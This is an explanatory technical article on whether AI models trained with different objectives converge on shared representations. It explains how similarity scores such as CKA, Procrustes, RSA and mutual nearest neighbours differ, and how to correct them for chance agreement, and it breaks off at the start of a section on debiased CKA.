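# Measuring whether AI models trained with different objectives share a representation: similarity scores and how to read them

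## Representations, training objectives and the score of 0.16

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that a model computes internally for an input such as a sentence or a picture. Some researchers hold that AI models are converging on one representation of the world, even when they are trained on different tasks and different kinds of data. The best-known version of this claim is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that neural networks are moving towards a shared statistical model of reality. The title compares models trained on text and images to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of real things. The paper's main evidence is a similarity score between language models and vision models, which rises as the language models improve and reaches 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

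### What a representation is and how to compare two of them

A neural network consists of layers, each with many artificial neurons, often thousands. Each neuron has some level of activation for a given input, and the activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector. This vector is the layer's representation of the input. Every layer has its own, so researchers comparing models have to state which layer they use. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate vector for each, so researchers also need a rule for combining the vectors of a whole caption into one.

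Vectors within a single model are easy to compare. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), a language model's vector for "dog" is fairly close to its vectors for "pet" and "furry" and further from its vector for "molasses".

Vectors from different models can't be compared this way, because the third number in one model's list doesn't correspond to the third number in another's. The lists often differ in length too. The language models examined in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) have between 1,536 and 5,120 numbers per vector. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) points out that even if someone runs the same training procedure twice on the same data, the two vectors for "cat" will point in different directions, since each run starts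 from random numbers. But "cat" will still relate to everything else in the same way.

Suppose the second run gives a rotated copy of the first, so that g(x) = Q f(x), where f(x) and g(x) are the two vectors for input x and Q is a rotation. Every number in the vectors may change, but the inner product of two vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) stays the same: ⟨Q f(x), Q f(y)⟩ = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩. For vectors of equal length, the inner product is large when they point the same way, so it measures how similarly a model represents two inputs.

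Researchers therefore give both models the same n inputs and compute the inner product of every pair of representations within each model. This gives two n-by-n tables, called Gram matrices, and an alignment score summarizes how similar they are in one number. For example, two language models would probably both place "cat" near "dog" and far from "jellyfish", but they might differ on whether "dog" is closer to "cat" or to "wolf". The method also works when the models take different kinds of data, provided the inputs come in pairs. On their project page, Huh and colleagues give the example that a text model and an image model are aligned if the words "apple" and "orange" are about as similar in the text model as pictures of an apple and an orange are in the image model.

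### Training objectives

A training objective is the quantity that the training process optimises. Four kinds come up throughout the literature on alignment scores:

- Next-token prediction: the model estimates the next token from the ones before it. Large language models start out this way.
- Masked prediction: the training process hides some tokens of a text, or some patches of an image, and the model fills them in from what remains. BERT does this with text and MAE (masked autoencoder) with images.
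- Contrastive matching: the model learns to give similar vectors to inputs that belong together and dissimilar ones to inputs that do not. CLIP does this with images and their captions.
- Classification: the model assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels, such as the object categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

For text, next-token prediction and masked-token prediction are closely related. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) treats both as predicting a token from its context, which is either the preceding tokens or the visible tokens around a gap. DINOv2, the vision model that appears most often in this field, learns from images alone by matching different crops of the same photograph.

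### Why the objective matters

The question has become pressing because researchers disagree about whether the training objective of language models limits what they can learn. According to *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), next-token prediction rewards a model for giving high probability to observed text but does not require it to track changes in the situation the text describes. Part of the failure to model the world might therefore come from the objective itself, regardless of scale or data. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, goes further. In Dubois's summary of his view in *From Tokens to States* (2026), general intelligence requires abandoning token prediction for systems that predict in terms of internal representations.

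One reply is that training on a simple objective can produce complex mechanisms. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, compare this with evolution, in which selection for survival and reproduction led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, add that developers then train these models to answer questions and give advice, which changes what the models are for. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes a similar point about the tools that surround a finished model. These arguments show that the objective does not rule out a model of the world, but not that any language model has acquired one.

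Similarity scores may provide some evidence on whether language models have a model of the world. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if language models had no such model, their representations should be unrelated to those of vision models, because the two kinds of model learn from separate sources that, in their view, have only the world in common. They compared fourteen models of each kind and found that, within each family of language models, larger ones resembled the vision models more closely.

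If every objective led to the same representation, next-token prediction would limit a language model's understanding much less than its critics fear. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that advocates of training on text alone have read the Platonic hypothesis this way, reasoning that if the kind of data makes no difference in the end, one might as well use text, which is the most convenient. That inference requires strong agreement between representations, and two models that match on a few broad features but differ on the rest would give it little support.

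An alignment score can't settle what a model's internal states are about. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) distinguish the engineering sense of "representation", an internal encoding that is useful for some operation, from the philosophical sense, in which an internal state is about something. Suppose a state activates for dogs and also for horses in bad light. It could represent dogs, or it could represent both dogs and badly lit horses. Two models can share such a state, and the match wouldn't show which of these it represents. A low score also wouldn't show that language models represent the world poorly, since a model might capture the world well but organize the information differently from other models.

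### How the experiment worked

Language models cannot take images as input, so Huh and colleagues gave them captions and gave the vision models the matching pictures. They used 1,024 image-caption pairs from WIT, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia. The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, and ranged from about half a billion to 65 billion parameters. The vision models were transformers of various sizes and five kinds: ImageNet classifiers, MAE, DINOv2, CLIP, and CLIP further trained on ImageNet labels.

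For each pairing of a language model with a vision model, the procedure ran as follows:

1. They fed the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model and recorded the activations at every layer.
2. They reduced each layer to one vector per input. For captions they averaged over all tokens. For pictures they took the class token, an extra position in which a vision transformer collects information about the whole image.
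3. They clipped values above the 95th percentile, because transformers tend to produce a few extreme activations that would otherwise dominate the comparison, and they scaled the vectors to equal length.
4. For each picture they listed the k = 10 other pictures with the nearest vectors, and for its caption the ten nearest captions. The share of pairs that appeared on both lists, averaged over all 1,024 inputs, is the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score.
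5. They computed this score for every combination of a vision layer with a language layer and kept the highest.

Some of these choices affected the outcome. Using only the last token of a caption, instead of the average over tokens, gave no strong sign of alignment. Wrapping the caption in a prompt and then taking the last token gave a trend similar to the one from averaging, at slightly lower scores. The reported score is the maximum over pairs of layers, because nobody knew in advance which layers would agree. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 such pairs, and the highest of 768 scores will be higher than a typical one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that taking the maximum inflates scores, and more so for deeper models.

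They then compared the scores with language-modelling skill, which they measured on four million tokens of web text as 1 minus bits-per-byte. Bits-per-byte is the average surprise per byte of text, so a model that predicts better has a lower figure and a higher skill. The better a model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. A Bau Lab summary notes that, in the comparison with DINOv2, the smallest BLOOM model was the worst at language and the least aligned, and LLaMA 65B ranked highest on both measures. Better vision models also aligned more closely with the language models.

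CLIP scored higher than the vision models trained without text, as expected from its training to match images to captions. Its alignment fell after further training on ImageNet classification, which is weak evidence within the study that the training objective affects the representation.

### What 0.16 amounts to

A score of 0.16 with k = 10 means that, on average, 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. If the two lists of neighbours were unrelated, each neighbour on one would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of appearing on the other, which gives about 0.1 shared neighbours per input. The models therefore share about 16 times as many neighbours as expected by chance, but they still differ on an average of 8.4 out of ten. Because 1.6 is an average, the overlap could be modest for every input, or large for some and zero for many others.

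Near the end of their paper, Huh and colleagues ask whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong alignment, with noise making up the rest, or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. They leave the question open.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is open about how it came to count neighbours. The first score tried was centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard score that compares the two tables of inner products as a whole. It showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind of data. The paper argues that CKA is too strict, because it may not matter exactly how similar an orange and Bill Gates are in each model's representation. That argument is reasonable, and the paper also reports results for the other scores. But neighbour counting was chosen after CKA had shown little, so the clear upward line is partly a result of the choice of score.

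There are three separate questions: whether the models agree at all, whether their agreement is growing, and how much they agree. They do agree, at about sixteen times the chance level, but Koepke and colleagues object that exceeding chance is a weak test, since identical representations would match at every level of detail.

Most of the excitement over the hypothesis rests on the similarity score rising as models improve, but a score can climb steadily and still end up low. No model can predict text perfectly, so language-modelling skill has an upper limit. A score that rises linearly with that skill therefore has a limit too, which may be far below 1. Researchers disagree about whether the trend continues for newer models. Koepke and colleagues found that it flattens on the Wikipedia pairs, while Herbst and colleagues found that it persists where captions are clean and informative.

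The level of a similarity score indicates how much two models agree, but it means little without a baseline, such as the score between two vision models. The dispute over next-token prediction is mainly about how much models agree now. A rising trend shows at most that the training objective may matter less in the future.

### More than the objective changes

LLaMA and DINOv2 also differ in more than their training objectives. LLaMA learned from text and DINOv2 from photographs, and a caption leaves out much of what its picture shows. A high score would be impressive because the representations would agree despite all these differences, but a low score is hard to interpret. It could come from the objectives, the training data, or the different information that a sentence and a photograph carry.

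To isolate the effect of the training objective, researchers have to hold everything else fixed. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained text models on a single corpus and scored them against DINOv2 on the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. After 900 million training samples, the model trained with next-token prediction scored 0.111. A model trained to pull together the representations of two descriptions of the same scene scored 0.184, above the 0.154 of Qwen2.5-72B, a language model several hundred times larger. The objective can therefore change the score considerably. However, these scores compare each text model with a vision model, so they don't show how similar the text models are to each other.

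*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) reports a direct comparison of that sort. The researchers trained the same small architecture once to predict the next token and once to classify sentences as correct or incorrect. The similarity between corresponding layers of the two models was only about 0.08. This number can't be compared directly with 0.16, because it is a correlation and 0.16 is a share of common neighbours.

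## Choosing a score: CKA, RSA, Procrustes and mutual nearest neighbours

The choice of score can decide the result, as it did when Huh and colleagues moved from CKA to counting neighbours. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, put the number of comparison methods at over 100, but most of the debate about convergence relies on four: CKA, Procrustes similarity, RSA and the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score.

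To see how the scores differ, suppose four pictures show a black cat, a white cat, a black car and a white car, and each model represents a picture by a single number, its position on a line.

| | Black cat | White cat | Black car | White car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Model B | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Both models encode the kind of object and its colour. In model A, most of the line separates cats from cars, while in model B, most of it separates black from white. How similar are the two models?

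### Centred kernel alignment

CKA compares the two models' Gram matrices. For its standard (linear) version:

1. Write model A's representations as a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each feature, and model B's as a table Y. Subtract from every column its mean.
2. Compute the two Gram matrices, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
3. Treat K and L as two long lists of n² numbers and take the cosine of the angle between them:

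CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

In the example, both models have a mean of 2.5. After centring, model A has −2.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and model B has −2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and 2.5. With only one feature per model, CKA equals the squared correlation between these two lists. The products of the paired values sum to 6.25 − 2.25 − 2.25 + 6.25 = 8, and each list has a sum of squares of 17, so the correlation is 8/17 = 0.47 and CKA is 0.22.

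*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA to the study of neural networks. Statisticians already knew the linear version as the RV coefficient. The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of squared inner products between every feature of one model and every feature of the other, so there is no need to match neurons between the models.

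Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling a representation leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Whether it should is disputed, because a network's next layer can undo any invertible linear change and keep the network's outputs the same. Kornblith and colleagues argue that the score should change, because a score that ignores all such changes typically gives the same value for any representations once a layer has at least as many features as there are inputs. They also found that networks trained from different random starting points share their largest directions of variation, so the relative size of directions carries information. In their tests, CKA matched corresponding layers of such networks where earlier scores failed.

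### Procrustes similarity

In Greek myth, Procrustes made his guests fit the bed by stretching them or cutting them short. The score with his name measures how well one cloud of points fits onto another. One centres both tables, adds columns of zeros to the narrower one, and looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings Y closest to X:

Procrustes similarity = max over Q of ⟨X, YQ⟩ / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖)

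Here ⟨X, YQ⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, and ‖X‖, the length of X, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the two lengths removes differences in overall scale. The best Q comes from the singular value decomposition of XᵀY, which finds matching directions in the two models and gives a singular value for the strength of each match. With this Q, the numerator is the sum of the singular values.

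On a line, we can only leave model B as it is or flip it, so the similarity is the absolute value of the correlation, which is 0.47.

Procrustes similarity and CKA are unaffected by the same changes, but they weight directions differently. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* that CKA sums the squares of the singular values, so the largest directions dominate it. Suppose two models share one direction with a variance of 10, and each has a second, unrelated direction with a variance of 5. Procrustes similarity is 10/15 = 0.67 and CKA is 100/125 = 0.80. Procrustes is the better choice when the smaller directions matter, and it also gives the rotation that best aligns one model's representation with the other's.

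### Representational similarity analysis

RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and species. It measures the distance between every pair of the n inputs within each model, lists the n(n − 1)/2 distances in the same order for both models, and correlates the two lists.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Black cat, white cat | 1 | 4 |
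| Black cat, black car | 4 | 1 |
| Black cat, white car | 5 | 5 |
| White cat, black car | 3 | 3 |
| White cat, white car | 4 | 1 |
| Black car, white car | 1 | 4 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is −4/14 = −0.29. The Spearman correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank, is −0.09. Both are negative because four of the six pairs are close together in one model and far apart in the other. CKA and Procrustes similarity can't show this because they can't go below zero.

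Rotating or rescaling a representation doesn't change the RSA score. With Pearson correlation, adding a constant to all the distances doesn't change it either. With Spearman correlation, the score stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the distances. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that, in general, the function used to compare inputs within a model determines which changes can affect the final score.

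Spearman RSA suits cases where there is no reason to think a given distance means the same in both models. Its weakness is that it weights every pair of inputs equally. With 1,024 inputs there are 523,776 pairs, and most of them consist of inputs that have little to do with each other.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

This is the score behind the figure of 0.16. With N_A(i) and N_B(i) standing for the k nearest neighbours of input i in models A and B, its formula is:

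s = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

With k = 1 in the example, the black cat's nearest neighbour is the white cat in model A and the black car in model B. The other three inputs also have different nearest neighbours in the two models, so the score is 0. With k = 2 the score is 0.75, but this is close to the two thirds that random lists would share on average, because each input has only three possible neighbours.

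The mutual nearest-neighbour score tolerates more than the other three. It stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the distances from each input, even if the distances from one input change differently from the distances from another. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) gives an example of why this might be useful. When a flat sheet of points is rolled up like a Swiss roll, distances along the sheet stay the same, yet CKA and Procrustes similarity are low because the overall shape has changed. If the points lie densely enough, each one keeps its nearest neighbours, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score would still be high. However, the score contains no information about how the neighbourhoods are arranged relative to one another.

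### Why the values are not interchangeable

| Score | Value in the example | Possible range | Unchanged by rotation and uniform rescaling | Unchanged by any order-preserving change of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.22 | 0 to 1 | Yes | No |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.47 | 0 to 1 | Yes | No |
| RSA, Pearson | −0.29 | −1 to 1 | Yes | No |
| RSA, Spearman | −0.09 | −1 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
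| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes |

These five values describe the same pair of models, so a score of 0.5 means different things on different measures. For one-dimensional representations, a CKA of 0.5 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.71 describe the same amount of agreement. A neighbour score of 0.5 means that, on average, half of each list of nearest neighbours matches, and CKA has no equivalent.

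The problem also arises with real data. Cloos and colleagues took five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains and adjusted random data until it scored highly against them. They noted the score at which a simple classifier could read most of the task-relevant information, such as which feature the monkey was attending to, from the adjusted data. For one set of recordings, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For angular Procrustes, a variant based on the angle of the fit, it was about 0.5 on one set and about 0.8 on another. They concluded that no fixed threshold marks a good score. By the same reasoning, we cannot infer the CKA between language and vision models from their score of 0.16.

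### Which kinds of agreement imply which

Although the values don't convert into each other, there is an order among the kinds of perfect agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, set it out, from the strictest to the loosest:

1. All distances are the same, up to a common factor. This is what a CKA of 1 requires, and a Procrustes similarity of 1 requires it too.
2. All distances are the same up to a common factor and an added constant, which gives a Pearson RSA of 1.
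3. All distances come in the same order, which gives a Spearman RSA of 1.
4. Each input ranks the other inputs in the same order of distance.
5. Each input has the same k nearest neighbours, which gives a mutual nearest-neighbour score of 1.

Agreement at any level implies agreement at all the levels below it. (The overlap of minimum spanning trees, another score in this literature, follows from level 3 but neither implies level 5 nor follows from it.)

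A perfect score on a looser measure doesn't guarantee a perfect score on a stricter one. Two models can both place the cats as each other's nearest neighbours, and likewise the cars, while only one of them places the cats closer together than the cars. The neighbours then match at k = 1, but the order of distances differs. A third model with positions 0, 1, 10 and 11 has the same order of distances as model A, so Spearman RSA and the neighbour score are both 1, but CKA is 0.98 because the gap between cats and cars is wider.

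A change that preserves the order of all distances can lower CKA slightly or drastically. Shi and colleagues start from vectors of unit length and replace each inner product Kᵢⱼ with exp(β(Kᵢⱼ − 1)), where β is a positive number. This preserves the order of all distances. As β grows, the distances between inputs become nearly equal, and the CKA between the original and altered versions approaches √(D/(n − 1)), where n is the number of inputs and D is the effective dimension of the original, meaning the number of directions over which its variation is spread. With 1,024 inputs and an effective dimension of 10, the limit is about 0.10, even though both versions give every input the same ranking of neighbours.

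Shi and colleagues proved that different training objectives can cause this kind of distortion in an idealised model of contrastive learning with finitely many inputs. In that model, two contrastive objectives lead to the same order of distances but stretch the distances differently. The prediction failed for networks they trained on images outside those idealised conditions, where all 64 pairs of models differed even in which inputs were neighbours. Order-preserving distortion is therefore a possible but not yet established explanation for a low CKA between models trained with different objectives.

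The original argument for convergence, by Huh and colleagues, has a gap between its theory and its evidence. In their idealised analysis, models end up agreeing on all distances, which is the strictest kind of agreement in this ordering. Their evidence concerns agreement on neighbours, which is close to the loosest kind, so even a neighbour score of 1 would not prove their full claim. Gröger and colleagues claim only that models converge on local neighbourhoods, which is closer to what a neighbour score can support.

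All of this holds only for perfect agreement. Real scores are never perfect, so a strict score can be high while a loose one is low. For example, if three inputs sit at 0, 1 and 2.1 in one model and at 0, 1.1 and 2.1 in another, CKA is 0.997, but the neighbour score at k = 1 is only 0.67 because the middle input's nearest neighbour has changed. Shi and colleagues mention a more worrying case, in which CKA can come close to 1 for unrelated representations with very many features while the neighbour score stays at chance. It's therefore unsafe to infer a high neighbour score from a high CKA, or the reverse.

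### From a high CKA to a good Procrustes fit

CKA and Procrustes similarity reach 1 under the same conditions, so one would expect them to be linked near the top. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved such a link. A CKA close to 1 means that the two centred Gram matrices are nearly identical after rescaling, and if the Gram matrices are nearly identical, some rotation must bring the points themselves close together. Their bound on the typical distance that remains between matched points is

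error ≤ (2r)^¼ · ‖L‖^½ · (1 − CKA)^¼

where L is the centred Gram matrix of the model being fitted, divided by n, and r is the rank of the difference between the two Gram matrices, which is at most the two models' feature counts added together.

The fourth root makes this a weak guarantee in practice. Squaring the bound and dividing by the model's total variance shows that the unexplained share of the variance is at most √(2r(1 − CKA)/D), where D is again the effective dimension. With 1,024 inputs, r can be as high as 1,023. If r is that high and D is 20, the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only when CKA exceeds 0.99.

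Cloos and colleagues adjusted artificial data to reach different combinations of CKA and angular Procrustes scores against one set of brain recordings. A high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but a high CKA did not guarantee a high Procrustes score. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it applies to scores very close to 1 and the experiment covers the wide range below that.

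If one allows a looser kind of fit, the link breaks in the other direction. Linear regression can stretch each direction by a different amount, and Yamins and Nayebi show that two representations can predict each other perfectly by regression while their CKA is close to zero. Their construction uses duplicated neurons. Suppose one network has M neurons that respond to the kind of object and one that responds to colour, while another network has one neuron for kind and M for colour. Both can compute exactly the same outputs. If kind and colour are uncorrelated and vary equally, their CKA is

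CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

For M = 10, CKA is 0.20. Procrustes similarity also falls, to 0.57, because a rotation can't undo unequal weights. A perfect Procrustes fit still implies a CKA of 1, but a good regression fit doesn't imply a high CKA.

Whether a CKA of 0.20 is the wrong answer here depends on the question being asked. Yamins and Nayebi treat the number of copies as irrelevant to the task and propose removing its effect before comparing models. Kornblith and colleagues would reply that the weight a network gives to a direction is part of its representation. Both measures are useful for judging whether two training objectives lead to the same representation, because a regression would show that the two networks contain the same information and CKA would show that they organise it differently.

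### What benchmarks have found

One could also settle the choice by experiment, using models whose similarity is known in advance. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, did this on a large scale. They tested 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets, covering text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). There were six tests:

- Does similarity fall as the difference in accuracy between two models grows?
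- Does it fall as their individual predictions diverge?
- Can the measure tell models that learned from correct labels from models that learned from partly or wholly random ones?
- Can it tell models that relied on a planted shortcut, a feature that gives away the label, from models that could not?
- Can it tell apart models whose training data contained different amounts of artificial variation?
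- Within one model, are neighbouring layers more similar than distant ones?

No measure did best everywhere. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a close relative of the mutual nearest-neighbour score, did best for images. Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half, and RSA did not stand out.

The results vary just as much within a single model. The table gives some of them for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet18, an image classifier, on 100 ImageNet categories. A value of 1 means models from the same group always scored as more similar than models from different groups.

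| Measure | Random labels, text | Random labels, images | Shortcuts, text | Shortcuts, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard (neighbours) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

On text, CKA was the best of these four scores at detecting random labels and the worst at detecting shortcuts, and the reverse was true of mutual nearest neighbours. All four detected the shortcuts in the image models.

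ReSi provides limited evidence about training objectives because all its models ended up as classifiers, the comparisons between models used only the last layer, and no test compared one objective with another. The study by Wu and colleagues is more relevant because some of its 35 image models learned from labels and others did not. It tested how well four measures separated six families of models. Its main metric, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical spread. The d′ was 3.95 for RSA, 3.59 for a method that matches individual neurons, 3.03 for Procrustes and 2.02 for linear regression. Methods with more freedom to fit one model to another separated the families less well.

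This test does not show that RSA is the best score for studying convergence. A measure scores higher on it by finding differences between model families, but models from different families may really have become alike, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A measure that correctly detected this would score lower. Wu and colleagues also left out CKA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

Later work hasn't identified a single best measure either. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) introduces new measures, runs them on ReSi and a second benchmark, and describes performance as very dependent on the task. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found a consistent ranking of measures across image models and the human visual cortex. But it tested only how well the measures recovered known groupings, and a combination of several measures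 did better than any single one. It is sensible to support a claim about convergence with at least one strict score and one loose one, and to explain any disagreement between them.

### Conventions that change the number

Two papers can use the same name for a score and still calculate different things. Cloos and colleagues collected about 100 measures from 14 software packages and found at least 12 variants of CKA alone. The four pictures show how much such details can matter:

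| Score | Convention | Value |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Centred | 0.22 |
| | Not centred | 0.62 |
| | Converted to an angle | 0.14 |
| Procrustes | Correlation after the best fit | 0.47 |
| | Share of variance explained (R²) | 0.22 |
| | Converted to an angle | 0.31 |
| RSA | Pearson, distances | −0.29 |
| | Pearson, squared distances | 0.00 |
| | Pearson, including each input's distance to itself | 0.35 |
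| | Spearman, distances or squared distances | −0.09 |
| Neighbours, k = 2 | Share of each list | 0.75 |
| | Jaccard similarity | 0.67 |

Without **centring**, the score depends on where the origin lies. Adding 100 to every position in both models would raise the uncentred score from 0.62 to above 0.999, although the arrangement of the inputs would not change. The centred and uncentred scores can also be equal. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) calculates both for a representation with four neurons, and in one case both are 0.82.

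**Distance or similarity.** *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes that some versions of RSA use distances and others use covariances. Linear CKA gives the same score from inner products as from squared distances, because centring the rows and columns turns one into the other, apart from a constant factor. RSA subtracts a single overall mean, so the choice affects its score. Inner products and distances give the same nearest neighbours if all vectors have the same length, but may not otherwise. In model A, for example, the white cat, at 1, is nearest to the black cat, at 0, but has its largest inner product with the white car, at 5.

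Squaring the distances gives more weight to pairs that are far apart. In the example, this changes Pearson RSA from −0.29 to zero but does not change Spearman RSA.

**Distance to itself.** Every input is at distance zero from itself in every model. Including these zeros adds agreement unrelated to the models, and here it changes a negative correlation to a positive one. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) follows the usual practice of correlating only the distances above the table's diagonal.

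**Papers report the Procrustes score in different forms.** Wu and colleagues report a correlation. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports an R² after reducing each representation to its 15 largest directions. Cloos and colleagues report an angle rescaled to between 0 and 1. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino give the formula for the squared distance that remains after the best rotation, which is 18 in the example. This distance has no upper limit and changes if one model's numbers double.

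Debiased CKA averages zero when the inputs are paired at random, but ordinary CKA does not, so values from the two are not comparable when there are few inputs.

**Preprocessing.** ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether the representations are first scaled to the same overall size. On the film reviews, the version without scaling separated the models with random labels at 0.86, and the version with scaling at 0.49. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations in each feature separately, so a model and a rotated copy of it may no longer get a score of exactly 1.

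## Finding the chance level and correcting for it

Two models that have nothing in common still get a positive score on most similarity measures. To measure this score, researchers shuffle the order of one model's inputs, so that, for example, its representation of a cat is compared with the other model's representation of a bridge. Shuffling keeps the way each model arranges its own inputs and removes only the correspondence between the models. The average score over all possible shuffles is the chance level.

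For the four pictures of cats and cars, there are only 24 ways to pair the inputs, so we can calculate the chance level exactly:

| Score | True pairing | Average over all 24 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| RSA, Pearson | −0.29 | 0 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A CKA of 0.22 is lower than the average for random pairings, and ten of the 24 pairings score at least as high, so it isn't evidence of even weak agreement. RSA has a chance level of zero because correlation uses only each distance's departure from the average, and these departures cancel out over all the shuffles.

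Chance levels fall as the number of inputs grows, but for some scores they are still large with 1,024 inputs.

### Neighbours and CKA

For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, the chance level is k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and n = 1,024, this gives 10/1,023 = 0.0098. The chance level doesn't depend on the number of features or the choice of layer.

The chance level of linear CKA depends on the effective dimension of the two representations. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of a representation along its principal directions, the effective dimension is

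D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Five directions with equal variance give D = 5. One direction with a variance of 10 and another with a variance of 5 give 15²/125 = 1.8, because the larger direction dominates. Shi and colleagues state the average of CKA over all shuffles:

chance level of CKA = √(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1)

This chance agreement comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry is the inner product of an input's representation with itself, which is never negative. Shuffling reorders these entries but keeps them on the diagonal, where they are always matched with the other model's diagonal entries. When a representation varies in many directions, its diagonal entries are large compared with the rest, so any two such Gram matrices look alike.

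If both representations have an effective dimension of 100 and there are 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 100/1,023 = 0.098. That is ten times the chance level of the neighbour score.

Random features show how bad it can get. Suppose a representation consists of d independent features, each with a variance of 1:

1. Each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is about d, so the n diagonal entries add up to about nd.
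2. The squared entries add up to about nd² on the diagonal and n²d off it.
3. The effective dimension equals the squared sum of the diagonal divided by the sum of all squared entries, which is (nd)² / (nd² + n²d) = nd/(n + d).

With d = 4,096 and n = 1,024, the effective dimension is 819, and the chance level is 819/1,023 = 0.80. Two tables of pure noise would therefore have a CKA of about 0.80, which most readers would take for strong agreement.

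Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) demonstrated the effect in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared a random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 features. CKA rose steadily with the number of features. By the formula above, it should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71.

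Trained models have much lower effective dimensions than noise. The largest Pythia model that Shi and colleagues tested also has 4,096 features, but on 1,024 inputs its effective dimension was no higher than 167 in any layer. For three sizes of LLaMA, paired with 17 vision models, the highest chance level among all pairs of layers averaged 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22, rising with model size. These levels are far below 0.80 but still high enough to matter.

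Gröger and colleagues attribute this to width, the number of features. They compared vision models of different widths within two families on the same 1,024 images, and the correction to CKA rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88). Shi and colleagues argue that the effect depends on effective dimension instead. When they reduced every model to its 128 largest directions, the trend in CKA with model size, measured at fixed layers in one family of language models, changed by at most 0.07. The two accounts are compatible if wider models usually have a higher effective dimension.

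Chance agreement also inflates CKA when two models really do have something in common. Suppose that each feature of model A has a correlation of 0.5 with the matching feature of model B and with no other. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25. With 4,096 features and 1,024 inputs it is about 0.85, and Gröger and colleagues proved that it approaches 1 as the number of features grows, whatever the true value. A simple correction works well here. If s is the score and c is the chance level, then

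corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

The corrected score is 0 when the original score is at the chance level and 1 when it is perfect. In the example, the corrected score is (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25, which is the true value.

Applying the same correction to the neighbour score of 0.16 between language and vision models gives (0.16 − 0.0098)/(1 − 0.0098) = 0.152, so very little of the original score is due to chance.

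### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal entries cause the chance agreement in CKA, one remedy is to leave them out. Debiased CKA works as follows:

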